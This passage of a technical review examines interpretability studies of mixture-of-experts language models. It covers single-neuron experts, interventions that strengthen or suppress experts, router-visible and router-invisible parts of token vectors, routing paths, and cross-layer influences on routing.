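The router reduces the token's vector from 1,024 numbers to 64 and scales the result to length one, which gives the token a position $p$. Each expert has a learned position $c_i$, also of length one, called its centroid. The expert's score is $30\,p\cdot c_i$, which is 30 times the cosine of the angle between $p$ and $c_i$. A softmax converts the scores into affinities, and the router rescales the selected experts' affinities to sum to one. One version of the model selects 12 experts per token at once. Another selects four, adds their output to the token's vector, and repeats this twice, each time with the updated vector.

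Ternovtsii and Bilak interpret an expert by multiplying $v_i$ by the matrix that turns vectors into next-token scores and listing the ten words whose scores rise most. This is direct logit attribution applied to a fixed direction, so it requires no input text. Expert 733 in layer 5 promotes "London", "Paris", "Berlin" and "Rome", and expert 760 in layer 7 promotes "before", "after", "prior" and "earlier".

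Most experts are less clear. After inspecting the lists for all 8,192 experts, Ternovtsii and Bilak judged that about 15 percent stay within one category. Another 8 percent turn one kind of word into another, such as verb stems into suffixes, and 12 percent collect very common words and fragments left by the tokenizer. The remaining 65 percent are moderately polysemantic. Ternovtsii and Bilak still describe the experts as "monosemantic by construction". The construction guarantees only that each expert writes along one line, and one direction can promote unrelated words. Each neuron in a dense model also writes along one line, and many neurons are polysemantic.

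Herbst and colleagues found usable labels for most of the much larger experts they examined, though they judged their labels differently. There is no sign that shrinking experts to one neuron makes them easier to label.

### The word "bank" in two contexts

Ternovtsii and Bilak also tested whether the router distinguishes two senses of a word. They gave "muddy river bank" and "The central bank" to the version of the model that selects four experts in each of three rounds, and compared the experts selected for "bank". The two contexts shared one expert in each of the first two rounds and two in the third. The paper reports one shared expert as an overlap of 14.3 percent, because it is one of seven distinct experts selected across both contexts, and concludes that the routes differ by 86 percent. In those rounds, three of the four experts selected for each context differ, or 75 percent.

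The few experts selected in both contexts promote determiners and other function words. This suggests that some experts handle the grammatical role of "bank" and others its meaning, but the example is a single pair of phrases. The words before "bank" also differ, and attention has already mixed information from them into the vector for "bank". If "muddy river bank" and "grassy river bank" shared equally few experts, the router would be separating contexts rather than senses.

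### Strengthening and suppressing chosen experts

The readings would be more useful for attribution if they predicted the effects of interventions. To strengthen an expert, Ternovtsii and Bilak moved the token's position towards the expert's centroid, replacing $p$ with $p+\lambda c_i$ and rescaling the result to length one. To suppress an expert, they prevented the router from selecting it. The table shows how the total probability of a category's words changed on prompts that suit the category, with $\lambda=1$ for strengthening.

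| Category | Expert strengthened | One expert suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| Time | +191% | −33.7% |
| Places | +41% | −23.2% |
| Numbers | +63% | 0.0% |
| Discourse ("moreover", "indeed") | +7% | −0.4% |

Strengthening the time expert raised the probability of a time word from 0.17 to 0.49. On a wider set of 44 prompts, including unrelated ones such as "The recipe calls for", the median increase was 321 percent, and the probability fell on only one. An increase of this size can still leave the probability low, as when it rises from 0.5 to 2.1 percent.

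Moving a token in the routing space changes its distance from all 1,024 centroids, so the move can bring in neighboring experts and displace others. The effect therefore belongs to a region of that space more than to one expert, as combined interventions show. When Ternovtsii and Bilak strengthened a time expert and a place expert in the same layer, the increase for time words fell from 567 to 41 percent. When the second expert was in a different layer, the increase was still 513 percent.

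Suppression is a more specific test because it blocks only one expert. It had almost no effect for numbers and discourse, which the paper attributes to the router rarely selecting those experts on the test prompts. Suppressing a random expert also changed nothing, but this is a weak control because at most 12 of a layer's 1,024 experts run on a token, so a random expert would usually have been idle. Blocking another expert that was running would be a fairer comparison.

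Two further interventions changed an expert's output. Replacing the output vector of the place expert lowered the probability of place words by 45.8 percent and had no effect on unrelated prompts. Zeroing the highest-weighted expert in layer 6 on "The patient was diagnosed with a serious" lowered the probability of "brain" from 15.6 to 3.9 percent. These results are good evidence that some one-neuron experts have strong and predictable effects, at least when the router selects them.

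### How one-neuron experts differ from deployed ones

An expert in a deployed model combines hundreds or thousands of neurons and can write in many directions, so no single list of words describes it. Ternovtsii and Bilak acknowledge that their results may not extend to larger experts, other text or models with billions of parameters.

The experts also contribute relatively little to performance in these small models. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (Ternovtsii and Bilak, 2026) reports a perplexity of 33.93 for the version that selects 12 experts per token. A dense model with the same number of parameters reached 29.36, but it ran 1,120 neurons per layer on every token. A smaller dense model with 12 neurons per layer reached 34.49, so choosing 12 of 1,024 neurons for each token lowered perplexity by less than 2 percent compared with always running the same 12. Most of the model's ability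 presumably comes from attention and the embeddings, which the expert readings don't describe.

Learned routing also mattered little. With random centroids that stayed fixed during training, perplexity was 35.03. Selecting experts in several rounds did not help either. The first two rounds moved the token's vector in similar directions (cosine similarity 0.805), and a single learned scaling factor worked as well as the extra rounds. In this model, then, a sequence of selections within a layer mostly strengthens one update. Sequences across layers could behave differently, since attention changes the token's vector between selections.

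### Separating what the router can use

Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026), in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, studied sequences across layers. They start from the fact that a router computes its scores by multiplying the token's vector $h$ by a matrix $R$ with one row per expert. Let $P$ be the projection onto the space spanned by these rows. The vector then splits into two parts at right angles to each other,

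$$h=Ph+(I-P)h,\qquad R\,(I-P)h=0.$$

The router's scores depend only on the first part. Suppose a router has the rows $(1,0,0)$ and $(0,1,0)$, and a token has the vector $(2,1,5)$. The first part is then $(2,1,0)$ and the second is $(0,0,5)$. Changing the 5 to −5 leaves the scores at 2 and 1, but it can change the output, because the selected expert processes the whole vector.

The visible part is small. It has at most as many dimensions as the layer has routed experts, which is 32 of 2,880 in gpt-oss-20b and 128 of 2,048 in Qwen3-30B-A3B. Ye and colleagues applied the split to these two models, to OLMoE and Granite-4-Tiny, and to GLM-4.5-Air and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which they list as the models with shared experts.

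Ye and colleagues trained probes to predict the first-ranked expert from each part. The visible part predicted the expert in the same layer about 99 percent of the time, but the one in the next layer only about 35 percent of the time. The invisible part predicted the next layer's expert 65 to 75 percent of the time. They conclude that each layer's experts use the invisible part to prepare the next routing decision. The invisible part can't influence the choice of expert in the current layer, but it still predicted that choice about 67 percent of the time because the two parts are correlated, so a successful prediction is not evidence of a causal effect.

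The probes recovered language, token identity and position mainly from the invisible part. Ye and colleagues infer that routing depends on more abstract functions. But in gpt-oss-20b the invisible part of a vector has at least 2,848 dimensions and the visible part at most 32, so a probe can use far more dimensions in the invisible part. Comparing the visible part with random parts of the same size would show how much of the difference in probe results comes from size alone.

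### Paths in place of single experts

In this study, a path is the sequence of first-ranked experts that a token passes through in consecutive layers. For gpt-oss-20b, Ye and colleagues used layers 8 to 16, so each path has nine experts. They recorded paths for about 10 million tokens of English, Chinese and Spanish text and grouped the tokens with identical paths.

Some groups contain words with related meanings in different languages. "Overseas" shares a path with two Chinese words for the same idea, and "cholesterol" and "sugar" share one with the Spanish "grasa" (fat). When the researchers traced 500 colons through all 48 layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B, colons in Python type annotations, before lists and in times of day followed visibly different routes. The paper's title summarizes the researchers' interpretation that experts are polysemantic and paths are monosemantic.

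Ye and colleagues don't measure single experts and paths on a common scale, and they rely largely on earlier work for the claim that experts are polysemantic. Their main numerical comparison is between parts of the token's vector. In each of the nine layers, they sorted tokens into 32 clusters by the vector's visible part, its invisible part or the full vector. They then grouped tokens that had the same sequence of clusters, sampled 100 groups of each kind, and used an automatic scorer to discard groups with no clear interpretation.

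For all three kinds, at least 95 percent of the groups passed. But a sample of ten tokens from each group contained, on average, 4.3 distinct tokens for the visible part, 1.4 for the full vector and 1.1 for the invisible part. The visible part therefore produced groups that were less tied to a single word, but hardly more interpretable. This supports the claim that routing groups different words with a common function, but not the abstract's statement that clusters of the visible part are "substantially more monosemantic", at least if that means easier to interpret.

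Paths have other limitations as units of attribution. Of the four experts that gpt-oss-20b selects in each layer, a path lists only the one with the largest gate value, and in experiments on other models, the largest gate value was a poor guide to which expert a prediction depends on. Every token has exactly one path, so a path can't receive a share of an output. Paths can identify tokens that the model processes similarly, but dividing the output among the parameters still requires measuring each expert's contribution. The study also didn't test whether changing a path changes the output.

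### How small groups become pure

Paths are hard to study statistically because there are so many of them. In gpt-oss-20b, nine layers of 32 experts allow 35 trillion paths, but the study had only 10 million tokens. *Path-Constrained Mixture-of-Experts* (Gu, Likhomanenko and colleagues, 2026) counted how often paths recur in a model with 24 layers of 16 experts, and found 6.26 million distinct paths among 7.18 million tokens. Only 0.92 million tokens repeated an earlier path, so at least 85 percent of the distinct paths occurred exactly once.

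A group with one token has a single meaning by definition, and small groups look purer than large ones even if the grouping is random. Suppose a text has four equally common kinds of token: names, verbs, numbers and punctuation. We put the tokens into groups at random and define a group's purity as the share of its most common kind. With two tokens, both are of the same kind a quarter of the time, which gives a purity of 1. Otherwise the purity is 0.5. The average is

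$$\tfrac14\times1+\tfrac34\times0.5=0.625.$$

The table gives the average for other sizes.

| Tokens per group | Average purity of random groups |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 63% |
| 4 | 53% |
| 10 | 42% |
| 100 | 30% |
| 1,000 | 27% |

The groups have no meaning at any size, but as they shrink, their purity rises from near the minimum of 25 percent to 100 percent. The difference in group size between experts and paths is much larger. If every expert in a layer of gpt-oss-20b ranked first equally often, each would rank first for about 300,000 of the 10 million tokens, while a group of tokens that share a nine-layer path might contain a few dozen.

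A fair test would compare each path with a random group of tokens of the same size. Ye and colleagues report no such baseline, but *RouterInterp* used random assignment as a baseline for single experts. A stricter test would group one expert's tokens by the similarity of their full vectors, with groups as small as the paths. Paths would have to do better than these groups to show that the sequence of experts adds something.

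Group size is unlikely to explain the best examples, because ten tokens drawn at random would rarely all concern exhibitions or brand names. But the paper shows selected examples, and the automatic scorer may be too lenient, since it accepted nearly all the groups of every kind. Scoring random groups as well would show how often the scorer detects a meaning where there is none.

Gu and colleagues report a similar pattern in their models, where some frequent paths mainly process punctuation, names or verbs of speech. To test how many paths a model needs, they took a variant in which neighboring layers share a router, found its most frequent paths early in training, and allowed only those for the rest of training. Average accuracy on eight benchmarks was 46.2 percent with 10 paths and 48.9 percent with 500, about the same as the 48.7 percent without a restriction. A model can evidently perform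 well without most of the distinctions among millions of paths. Grouping similar paths into a few hundred types might therefore give larger units whose purity is easier to test.

### How earlier components affect later routing

Shared experts never appear in a path, because the router doesn't select them. But they write to the residual stream, from which every later router computes its scores, so they can still help determine the path.

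Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Cross-Layer Contributions to Mixture-of-Experts Routing in LLMs*, developed a way to measure such effects. A router's score for an expert is a dot product with the sum of everything that earlier components wrote, so it can be split among them. For expert $n$ in layer $\ell$,

$$s_n=\frac{1}{\rho}\,r_n\cdot\Bigl(x_0+\sum_{c\le \ell}a_c+\sum_{c<\ell}m_c\Bigr).$$

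Here $x_0$ is the token's embedding, and $a_c$ and $m_c$ are the outputs of the attention and expert parts of layer $c$. The vector $r_n$ is the router's vector for the expert, including the normalization's learned weights, and $\rho$ is the normalization's divisor. The split is exact for a given token as long as $\rho$ keeps its actual value.

Li and colleagues measured a component's influence by the variance of its contributions to the scores of the experts in a layer, because adding the same amount to every score does not change which experts are selected.

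They applied this measure to OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Mixtral, using passages of 32 tokens. The outputs of earlier expert layers usually influenced routing more than attention outputs did, except in the first few layers. The influence of the token's embedding was strong in the first two expert layers and then fell rapidly.

A few experts had unusually long-lasting effects. In OLMoE, the influence of expert 9 in layer 1 peaked around layer 6 and again near layer 10. To test whether this influence changes which experts are selected, Li and colleagues removed each layer 1 expert's contribution from the scores in layers 5, 10 and 15. Removing expert 9's contribution changed the ranks of the selected experts far more than removing any other layer 1 expert's. Across the experts in layer 1, variance correlated with change in rank at 0.58 to 0.71, so it is a reasonable but imperfect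 guide to an expert's effect on the ranks.

Expert 9 also acts through expert 14 in layer 4. When Li and colleagues set expert 9's output to zero, expert 14's strong influence disappeared as well. When they set expert 14's output to zero, very little of expert 9's influence remained. They conclude that expert 9 activates expert 14, and that both must be present to affect later routing strongly. Because the two experts interact, dividing the effect between them would be as arbitrary as dividing recall in Qwen1.5-MoE between its shared and routed parts.

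Other selections hardly affect later routing. Replacing OLMoE's eighth-ranked expert with an unselected one, even the one the router ranked last, had little effect on the pattern of influence. Two tokens with slightly different sets of experts may therefore take similar routes through later layers.

### Shared experts outside the path

DeepSeek-V2-Lite is the only one of these four models with shared experts. Li and colleagues report no separate result for the shared experts, and their formula for a layer's output includes only the selected routed experts. The study therefore shows that expert layers affect later routing, but not how much of the effect comes from shared experts.

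The same method could measure it. If the output of layer $c$ includes a shared expert, that expert adds

$$\frac{1}{\rho}\,r_n\cdot E^{\text{shared}}_c(u_c)$$

to the later score, where $u_c$ is the vector it received. Since shared experts often enter the sum at full weight, a strong influence is plausible. Li and colleagues prove that a component's squared length limits the variance it can contribute, but they also found that long vectors don't always have high variance. A long shared output could point in directions that later routers don't use.

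Researchers would first have to subtract the shared expert's average contribution to each score, as with the shares of features. A contribution that raises one routed expert's score by the same amount for every token can increase the variance, but only the part that differs between tokens can send them along different paths.

In an example like the colons, a shared expert in layer 10 might distinguish a time of day from a type annotation, and the router in layer 11 might then send the two colons to different experts. The paths would differ at layer 11, although the shared expert in layer 10 made the distinction. Two tokens can also follow the same path while the shared experts write different vectors for them. Ye and colleagues found their groups of related words in gpt-oss-20b and traced the colons in Qwen3-30B-A3B. Neither model has shared experts, so these examples don't show how often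 either case occurs.

DeepSeek-V2-Lite would be a suitable model for testing this. Researchers could remove the token-specific part of the shared experts' output from the inputs of later routers, but leave it in place for attention and the experts, then count how many of the routers' selections change. This would separate the shared experts' effect on paths from their direct effect on the model's output. Ordinary ablation mixes the two.
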